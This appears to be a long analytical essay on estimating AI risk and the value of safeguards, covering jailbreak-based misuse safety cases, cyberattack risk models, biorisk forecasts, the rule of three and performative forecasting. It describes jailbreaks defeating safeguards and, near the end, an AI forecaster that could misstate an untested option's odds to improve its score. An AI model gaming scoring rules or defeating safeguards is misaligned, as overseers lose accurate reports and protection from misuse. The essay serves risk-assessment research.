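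According to *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, having more security systems was not by itself associated with fewer breaches. Hospitals benefited from more systems only if they were "substantive" adopters, which build security into daily work, rather than "symbolic" ones, which buy it largely to look responsible. Even then, the benefit took some time to appear.

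In a 2018 University of Alberta article, Emily Block, one of the researchers, compared the symbolic adopters to a homeowner who buys a burglar alarm and puts up the sign but never turns the alarm on. These hospitals had fewer breaches than the serious adopters, but only in the short term. The researchers' explanation is that a properly integrated system is difficult to build, and that hospitals struggle while they are building it.

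Better detection may explain part of the early gap, because a hospital that starts monitoring its network closely may find intrusions it would previously have missed. If so, substantive security worked sooner than the study suggests. Better detection can also make AI developers look worse.

A more basic weakness is that Angst and colleagues did not observe how hospitals used their security products. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches, with characteristics such as size, age and membership of a larger health system helping to predict the group. The smaller and older hospitals in the symbolic group may have had sincere managers but too few skilled staff. In that case, buying products would still not be enough, but the remedy would be training and hiring rather than a change of attitude.

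The study also covers breaches other than hacking. Many of the health breaches reported in those years involved lost or stolen laptops, and laptop thieves rarely want the data. The study could not show whether attacks were displaced from one hospital to another either.

The hospital results are a reason to distrust every measure of effort that outsiders use to judge AI developers, including safety headcount, computing power and the number of safeguards. The Gordon–Loeb formula treats the effectiveness of each dollar, *a*, as a constant, but in the hospitals it seems to have depended on which hospital was spending the money, and for some it was close to zero. AI has also had safeguards that failed or went unused, such as OpenAI's kill switch and the classifiers that AISI's staff had turned off.

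The delay also matters. A hospital that takes two years to learn to use a new system can then use it for many more, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in two years, and a safeguard that staff have tuned to one model may not fit the next.

### How far these results apply to AI

Only the inspection study shows that extra safety effort caused a fall in harm, and the fall was about 10 per cent. The airline and hospital studies are weaker evidence, but they suggest that results depend on the pressure managers are under and on how staff use the equipment they have. Waymo's much larger safety advantage comes from replacing the driver, so an AI developer should not expect a similar gain from doubling its safety budget.

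All four industries also had frequent small accidents to learn from. Small accidents help predict large ones only if the ratio between them is stable, and even on the road it is not. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo has had about 183 injury crashes and 3 serious ones, a ratio of 61 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones, which overstates the danger. With an AI model, the same method could just as well understate the danger, as Astra's contrasting results on office tasks and hacking exercises suggest.

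In most of these industries, technology changed slowly enough for accident records to stay relevant. An airliner can remain in service for decades. Waymo updates its software much more often, and it combines the crashes of all versions because each version has too few to compare on its own. In the IIHS data, its rate was 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, so an average over the whole period doesn't describe the current cars. Combining versions had little effect on the comparison, because the newer cars drove most of the miles and seem to have been safer. A new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and then the predecessor's record may be misleading.

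Finally, outsiders investigate accidents in these industries and collect much of the data. Police officers record car crashes without asking the manufacturer's permission. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened a case after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. The United States has no such board for AI, and outsiders such as METR rely heavily on developers for access to evidence.

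In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the accident. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it in December 2024. A developer that expects outsiders to check its account of an accident has much more reason to give an accurate one, and to spend money on preventing accidents.

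## How can a developer estimate its risk with and without safeguards?

To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, a developer needs to know its risk with and without the safeguard. Waymo can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. A developer worried about a pandemic or a very large cyberattack has almost no such events to count. It also observes only one of the two situations, because it either installs the safeguard or doesn't, so it has to estimate at least one of these risks, and usually both.

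Most developers' safety frameworks name a level of dangerous capability and list the safeguards the developer will add once a model reaches it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this approach doesn't measure risk itself, so a developer can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

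### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate its risk with and without safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. The paper's example concerns an imaginary AI assistant and "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

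The developer first estimates the risk that would exist without its assistant. Specialists in the threat estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year, how long they keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The developer then tests the assistant with its safeguards removed, and the specialists use the results to estimate how much this version would improve those people's chances.

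To estimate the effect of the safeguards, the developer pays testers to extract answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long they spend defeating the safeguards. Suppose a person needs *t* months with the unprotected assistant to reach some chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes *E* months more. Then

chance with safeguards after *t* + *E* months = chance without safeguards after *t* months

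In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up people's time.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each spends an hour defeating the safeguards for every hour of useful work, so everything takes twice as long. The numbers in the table are invented.

| How long people keep trying | People per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With unprotected assistant | With protected assistant |
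|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 4 months | 10 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.45 |

Someone who spends four months with the protected assistant gets as far as they would in two months with the unprotected one, so their chance of success is 3 per cent rather than 8. People who stop after a month get only two weeks' worth of help, which is too little to succeed under the model's assumptions.

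Existing risk accounts for 0.13 successes a year, so the assistant adds 1.87 without safeguards and 0.32 with them. The safeguards therefore remove 83 per cent of the risk that the assistant creates. If each success does $100 million of damage, the assistant with safeguards still adds $32 million of expected damage a year. The developer compares that figure with a limit it set in advance.

The weakest step is converting time into risk. Testers can measure how long a safeguard takes to defeat, but the delay prevents harm only if people give up, and nobody has good data on how long would-be mass killers persist. Clymer and colleagues rely on the specialists' judgement. Suppose that 20 people a year, rather than 10, kept trying for four months, and that only 20 stopped at two months. The protected assistant would then add 0.48 successes a year, 50% more than in the original estimate, even though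 the testers' results would be the same.

The example also assumes that people have to keep defeating the safeguards. The expert who beat one leading system's biology safeguards for the UK AI Security Institute needed a little over seven hours, or about one working day. If that work gave lasting access, someone with two months would still have more than 97 per cent of their time left, and under this model the safeguard would barely reduce the risk from someone that skilled. The imaginary developer bans accounts, buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its filters on newly discovered methods every 24 hours, so that no single method works for long.

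Someone might still publish a universal jailbreak that the developer cannot immediately fix. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because each misuse attempt takes months. A developer that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would stay below the limit. But this reasoning fails for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, and the researchers do not solve that problem. They also call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model.

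A developer that leaves other companies' models out of the calculation will overstate what its own safety work achieves. Suppose a rival's unprotected model would already lead to 1.5 successes a year, not 0.13. The developer's own unprotected assistant would then add only 0.5. Its safeguards could prevent no more than that, because the people they blocked would use the rival's model. In the original example, the same safeguards prevented 1.55 successes a year.

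### Breaking an attack into steps

A different approach starts with the attack rather than with the safeguard. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, which SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, then applied to cyberattacks. For each scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, the researchers multiply four factors:

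attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A developer can estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining wider access and encrypting the files. If any step fails, the whole attack fails. With three steps that have chances of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, an attempt succeeds 8 per cent of the time. If AI raises those chances to 30, 60 and 90 per cent, it succeeds 16.2 per cent of the time. The attack becomes about twice as likely to work, even though no step's chance of success rises by more than half.

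Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can underestimate the overall risk, however, because an AI model that is good at one step is usually good at the others. Suppose an attacker's model is equally likely to be weak, with a 20 per cent chance at each of three steps, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance at each. The average chance per step is 50 per cent, which gives 12.5 per cent when multiplied across the three steps. But the weak model succeeds at all three 0.8 per cent of the time and the strong one 51.2 per cent, so the true chance is the average of those, 26 per cent, or about twice the first estimate.

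A Bayesian network represents such links as arrows between uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the AI model's score on a cybersecurity test to the steps of the attack, the number of attackers and the damage, so a higher score can change all of these estimates together. A computer draws a value for every quantity, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

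Most of the inputs are judgements because little data exists on AI-assisted attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the inputs for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a particular test problem but nothing harder, and judged things such as how many attackers it would attract and how often each step of an attack would work. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their disagreements online and answered again.

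A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert. For the remaining eight scenarios, which ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by major states, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI as capable as the best systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chances of success or increased the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Among the steps of an attack, AI seemed to help most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this too varied between scenarios.

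The estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The imaginary experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates for a world without AI. The narrower ranges left out some of the rare, enormous losses and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

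The estimates were very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the imaginary experts' estimate. A few extreme outcomes raised the average of the human estimate above three-quarters of the simulated results. The human experts also weren't always consistent. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently after overlooking the starting value. Murray and colleagues published the exact numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, and advise against using them to make decisions.

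For a developer, the larger gap is that these risk models estimate only the risk without safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, through either a jailbreak or an open-weight model. To estimate the risk with safeguards, a developer could rerun the same network with the weaker help that attackers get from a jailbroken model, which often answers less accurately than an unprotected one. The developer would also have to estimate how many attackers give up and how many switch to something else.

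### Asking forecasters about a world with safeguards

A developer can ask forecasters to estimate the risk directly, once with safeguards and once without. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

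The institute also asked about a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was 1.25 per cent without further safeguards and 0.4 per cent with both of two safeguards. The first was a requirement that the most advanced models be closed and protected against jailbreaks. The second was a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

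AI had therefore added 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the two measures together removed 0.85 of those points. A single developer can't take credit for the whole reduction, because governments and suppliers are responsible for screening DNA orders, and even the requirement for closed, protected models applies to every frontier developer. The institute's summary reports only the two measures' combined effect.

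Even with separate figures, it would be difficult to divide the credit between AI safeguards and DNA screening. Suppose that the two work independently and that each, used alone, would remove the same share of the added risk. Each would then have to remove about 68 per cent. The first one introduced would lower the risk by 0.64 points, and the second by only 0.21. The AI safeguards would therefore lower the risk by three times as much without DNA screening as with it already in place.

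These forecasts also compare worlds that differ in more than the safeguards. A forecaster who imagines that all the major economies have passed a screening law may imagine that governments are more careful in general, and lower the risk estimate for that reason too. The estimate may then be closer to *P*(harm | safeguards) than to *P*(harm | do(safeguards)).

### How good were the forecasts?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2028 yet, but some of the assumptions behind these forecasts can already be checked. Most participants greatly underestimated how soon AI would match the top virologists on the test. They expected it to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the institute's work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

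A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that people made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results of the randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks with or without AI models.

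| Success at the core laboratory tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists knew the most about the work and made the largest errors, though the groups were too small to show much about virologists in general. Some of the models in the trial had their biological safeguards removed, so the result is mainly evidence about a developer's risk without safeguards.

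The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after the surprise. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 didn't change their estimate. They may have been stubborn, but there are also good reasons for a small change. The question covered accidental leaks from laboratories, which AI safeguards would do little to prevent, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025 did.

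The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory skill would therefore slightly more than double their risk estimate. A developer could use this ratio to convert uplift into risk. If its safeguards completely removed the fivefold uplift, the forecasters' figures imply that total risk would fall by 57 per cent, whereas a calculation from laboratory skill alone would suggest 80 per cent.

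The forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. The range for similar questions was much narrower after people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but forecasters who have read each other's answers can also converge on the same mistake.

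### What zero incidents prove

A developer may want to use its own record instead of this judgement. For example, it could try to estimate how dangerous its model could still be after 1,000 tests without an accident.

Suppose the true chance of an accident is *p* per run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest value they would still accept satisfies

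(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If customers gave the model 10 million similar tasks, that rate would mean 30,000 accidents.

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result is consistent with a rate of up to one every 570 hours or so. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled misusers who each tried for 40 hours would find about seven on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,700 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

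The rule gives almost no reassurance about catastrophes. Three years without an AI-assisted epidemic rule out only a yearly risk above 63 per cent (this figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough when *n* is 3). Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.3 per cent, the forecasters' estimate for any human-caused epidemic, would take 1,000 years without an AI-assisted one. A developer that has had no catastrophes before or after adding a safeguard has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the safeguard works.

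Murray and colleagues mention that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To prove this through flights alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers test the parts instead. If an accident requires three independent layers to fail, and each has passed 3,000 tests, for a total of 9,000, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to one in a thousand for each layer. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion for all three failing together.

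AI developers could test their safeguards in the same way, provided that the tests resemble real use and no single decision can disable several layers at once. One decision disabled several layers before the UK AI Security Institute's July accident.

### What developers publish

Developers have begun to publish conclusions about their overall risk, mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic assesses the dangers from its models in Risk Reports. It raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" between two of its system cards in 2026.

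A change like that is informative, since a company has little reason to make its own products sound more dangerous than they are. But labels such as "very low" have no fixed meaning, and one reader could take that one to mean one in a thousand while another takes it to mean one in a million. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their imaginary developer start by converting such labels into numbers.

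A developer's risk rating can get worse even when its safety work has become more effective, because the new model may be more capable. If the risk without safeguards rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and better safeguards leave a tenth of it rather than a fifth, the remaining risk rises from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, even though the safeguards now prevent 4.5 percentage points of risk rather than 0.8. Outsiders could see this only if the developer also published its estimate of the risk without safeguards.

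In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training. A case that a developer writes only before release comes too late to prevent accidents during training or testing, which is when several of the year's accidents happened. But a developer can't test a model before training it, so it has to predict the model's dangers and the strength of its safeguards, probably from the previous model. A safety case for Astra that relied on tests of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have greatly underestimated how often Astra completed supply-chain attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation.

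A safety case that depends on many claims is less certain than any one of them. If it needs ten independent claims to be true, and each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. A developer that is confident about each claim can therefore easily be too confident about the conclusion. However, an error in one claim doesn't always make the system dangerous, and a careful developer leaves a margin for mistakes.

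### The productivity that nobody has measured

The AI Futures Project proposes a numerical limit on risk instead of a verbal one. As an example, it suggests that each frontier company may create at most a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42 per cent. A clean record could not practically confirm that a company was complying, because by the rule of three it would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monthly risk was at most 1 per cent.

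Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could guarantee a limit of this kind and also guarantee that no stage of development would be delayed by more than a year, roughly the time a rival country might need to catch up. The answer depends on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

Gan's estimate that each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard is derived from other people's judgements. In the AI Futures Project's example, a system of safety cases and outside assessors cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace, and calculates how productive the research must be to produce that fall. The models of racing developers discussed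 earlier use the same 8.3 per cent figure, so their results also depend on this guess.

The same pause has a very different effect if the guess is wrong. The figures below use Gan's formula and keep the risk at full speed at 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Twice the assumed value | 17% |
| Assumed value | 40% |
| Half the assumed value | 57% |
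| Zero | 76% |

In the bottom row the pause makes things slightly worse, because the existing models remain in use and carry some danger while everyone waits.

A regulator's ability to keep both its promises depends just as much on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the proposed limit allows if nobody had done any safety research. Developers would have to halve its hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 available months at the assumed productivity, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. More computing power helps only to a degree, because Gan assumes that twenty times the usual amount makes safety research less than three times as fast.

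Developers can measure how many attacks a classifier blocks and how often a newly trained model oversteps its instructions. To convert these measurements into hazard, they need something like the uplift model, which relies on guesses about who attacks and for how long. For a loss of control over AI, the catastrophe in Gan's model, specialists don't even have past attackers to study.

How much a society should spend depends on the same unknown. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, even if people place no value on future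 generations.

Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how much risk the spending removes. A much simpler calculation than Jones's shows why this assumption matters. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, or roughly a year's GDP per person. Suppose each 1 per cent of a year's GDP spent on reducing the risk removes the same share of the remaining risk. The best total to spend is the amount at which another dollar would prevent a dollar of expected loss.

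| Share of remaining risk that each 1% of GDP removes | Best total spending, as a share of one year's GDP | Risk left, from a starting risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 0.014% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.995% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 1% |

The best amount to spend on safety never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, the same ceiling that Gordon and Loeb found for computer security. If safety work is very effective, a little money removes most of the danger. As safety work becomes less effective, the best amount rises, because the danger is still worth removing and each reduction costs more. The best amount drops suddenly to zero only when safety work achieves almost nothing. A developer that finds its safety research disappointing may therefore need to spend more on it, unless the research is so weak that the money would be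 wasted.

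## Can a forecast stay right when the forecaster can act on it?

A developer that forecasts a high risk from its next model will probably act to reduce it, and the forecast may then turn out wrong because people believed it. Public health officials have the same problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a self-defeating forecast of rising Covid-19 cases, which leads policymakers to impose social distancing that keeps cases down. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

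An economist can seal a forecast in an envelope so that nobody acts on it, but this doesn't work for an AI developer, because the developer who makes the forecast is also the one who acts.

### Forecasts that survive the reaction

Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion than Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied public forecasts in economics, while Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They proved that at least one forecast will still be true after everyone has reacted to it if people's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

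Suppose a model carries a 20 per cent risk of serious harm if nobody worries about it, and staff take more care the higher the announced risk. If the developer announces a risk of *q*, the actual risk becomes

*p* = 0.2 × e^(−10*q*)

If the developer announces a risk of 20 per cent, alarmed staff cut the actual risk to 2.7 per cent, so the announcement was far too high. If it announces 2 per cent, staff barely react and the actual risk is 16.4 per cent. The actual risk falls smoothly as the announced risk rises, and the two are equal at a fixed point of about 8.5 per cent, since 0.2 × e^(−0.85) ≈ 0.085.

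A similar argument works in general. The actual risk cannot be below an announced 0 per cent or above an announced 100 per cent, so if it changes without jumps as the announced figure rises, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

A developer still has to find the consistent forecast, and one method is to announce a figure, observe the resulting risk and announce that next time. Starting from 20 per cent, the forecasts in this example run 2.7, 15.3, 4.3 and 13.0 per cent, and gradually settle at 8.5. If staff react twice as strongly, so that the formula contains e^(−20*q*), the forecasts end up alternating between about 0.6 and 18 per cent and never settle at the consistent forecast of 6 per cent. The method fails for a catastrophe in either case, because the developer never observes the actual risk.

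### When no single forecast is right

Many safety commitments take effect at a threshold, so the developer's response to its forecast changes abruptly at that point. In the next example, a developer pauses only if it forecasts a risk above 10 per cent, and a pause cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

| Forecast | Developer's response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Carries on | 20% |
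| More than 10% | Pauses | 2% |

No forecast can be right when a forecast of 20 per cent leads to a pause that cuts the risk to 2 per cent, and a forecast of 2 per cent lets the work continue at a risk of 20 per cent.

A correct public forecast can face obstacles other than thresholds. Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*) extended the 1954 work to a model of a whole economy and found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

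*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can always be right on average, however people respond, by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the threshold example, the developer could announce 10 per cent with a probability of about 45 per cent, and 10.1 per cent otherwise. It would then pause about 55 per cent of the time, and the average risk would be about 10 per cent, as forecast. But anyone who knows the rule can work out that the actual risk is 20 per cent when the developer announces 10 per cent, and 2 per cent when it announces 10.1 per cent, so each individual forecast is badly wrong. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness, and shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

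A developer would do better to respond gradually. If it steadily strengthened its precautions as the forecast rose from 5 to 15 per cent, and the risk fell in a straight line from 20 to 2 per cent, a forecast of about 10.4 per cent would match the resulting risk. However, outsiders can check a promise to pause at a threshold more easily than a promise to take precautions in proportion to the forecast.

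### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

A predictive model is performatively stable if its use creates a world in which no other model would have predicted better. A bank that retrained a stable model on the latest loans would get the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the model have only small effects on the world.

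A stable forecast does not always lead to the lowest risk. In the first example above, the developer's forecast of 8.5 per cent is stable, but announcing 20 per cent would leave the public with a risk of only 2.7 per cent. A developer that cared only about safety would therefore exaggerate the risk, at least until its staff learned to discount its warnings.

There can also be several stable forecasts, some with much worse outcomes than others. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In this example, publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make that the actual probability of a run. The forecaster can honestly announce any of the three, but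 the bank's customers are far better off with 10 per cent.

Nor does a stable forecast always get the best score for accuracy. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between it and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so that lower scores are better. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the chance of heads is

0.70 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

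A forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right, and its average score is 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent is wrong, because it raises the chance of heads only to about 77 per cent, but it gets a better (lower) average score of 0.183. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no standard scoring rule avoids this problem in general. In their simulations, the forecasts with the best scores were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model predicts worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large margin. A developer that asks an AI model to forecast its risks faces the same problem, because developers train language models with one of these rules.

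### One forecast for each choice

The usual remedy is to make a separate forecast for each action. In the threshold example, a forecaster would put the risk at 20 per cent if the developer carries on and 2 per cent if it pauses. Both figures remain correct whatever the developer decides. Climate scientists do the same when they forecast temperatures under different levels of emissions.

Boeken and colleagues show that the remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. A risk forecast could easily violate the first condition. If a developer carries on after a forecast of 20 per cent risk, its staff may still be more careful than they would have been without the warning. The forecaster would then have to describe the action more precisely, for example as carrying on with extra monitoring.

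The second condition is harder to meet because danger often leads developers to pause, just as it often leads them to spend more on safety. In the invented figures below, one model in five is dangerous.

| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (20%) | 10% | 40% |
| Other models (80%) | 1% | 2% |

If the developer can recognise dangerous models and pauses only for those, harm follows 10 per cent of its pauses and 2 per cent of its decisions to carry on. A forecaster who knows the developer's habits, but not whether the current model is dangerous, would correctly give those two figures, which make pausing look five times as dangerous as carrying on. For its decision, the developer needs to know that the average risk would be 2.8 per cent if it always paused and 9.6 per cent if it never did.

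### What the coin market showed

Economists and bloggers have debated this problem in decision markets, where people bet on what will follow from each possible decision. A contract pays out only if the decision-maker takes the action it refers to, and otherwise the trader gets a refund. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to govern, a system he calls futarchy.

Critics object that the prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision, not what it causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. If Kim Jong Un's hold on power affected both the election and the chance of an attack, the price would link Clinton's election to an attack even if her election did nothing to cause it.

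In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran to test an idea from the blogger Dynomight. Coin A had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 per cent chance of being a trick coin that always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. Traders bet on both coins. The coin with the higher price at the end would be flipped, and bets on the other would be refunded. A day before trading closed, everyone would learn whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails.

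Coin A was the better choice given what people knew at the start, but traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's. Buyers of B would win if it turned out to be the heads coin. If it turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, nobody would flip it, and the buyers would get their money back. B's price was therefore close to the chance of heads given that B was flipped, which was much higher than 59 per cent.

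A developer could make the same mistake without any market. Suppose that in March it asks experts how dangerous a June launch would be, and the experts know it will cancel the launch if a safety test in May goes badly. They will give a low figure because they are considering only launches that follow a good test, so the figure doesn't justify skipping the test.

Hanson agrees that the coin prices were misleading, but says this was because new information arrived after traders set the prices and before the decision. He recommends holding the market immediately before the decision, letting people with inside information trade, and including "wait" as an option. This would deal with the safety test in May. It would work less well if the developer's leaders had private information they could not share with the forecasters.

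### Keeping forecasters honest about the road not taken

Even when forecasters are asked the right question, nobody can check the forecast for an action the developer didn't take. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A manager chooses whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A would succeed 50 per cent of the time and project B 25 per cent.

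An honest adviser leads the manager to choose A, and gets an average accuracy score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the adviser falsely gives A only a 20 per cent chance, the manager chooses B. The adviser's forecast for B is honest, and B is easier to predict, so the average score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because the manager never tries A. An adviser on AI risk with the same incentive would favour whichever choice has the more predictable result, which will often be a pause.

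In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honesty by making the decision partly random. The manager might follow the forecasts 99 per cent of the time and take the other option the remaining 1 per cent. The adviser's score for the chosen option is multiplied by 1/0.99 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so each forecast counts as much on average as if its option were certain to be chosen. The lie about project A now worsens the adviser's average score for A from 0.25 to 0.34, and steering the manager towards B brings the adviser no benefit.

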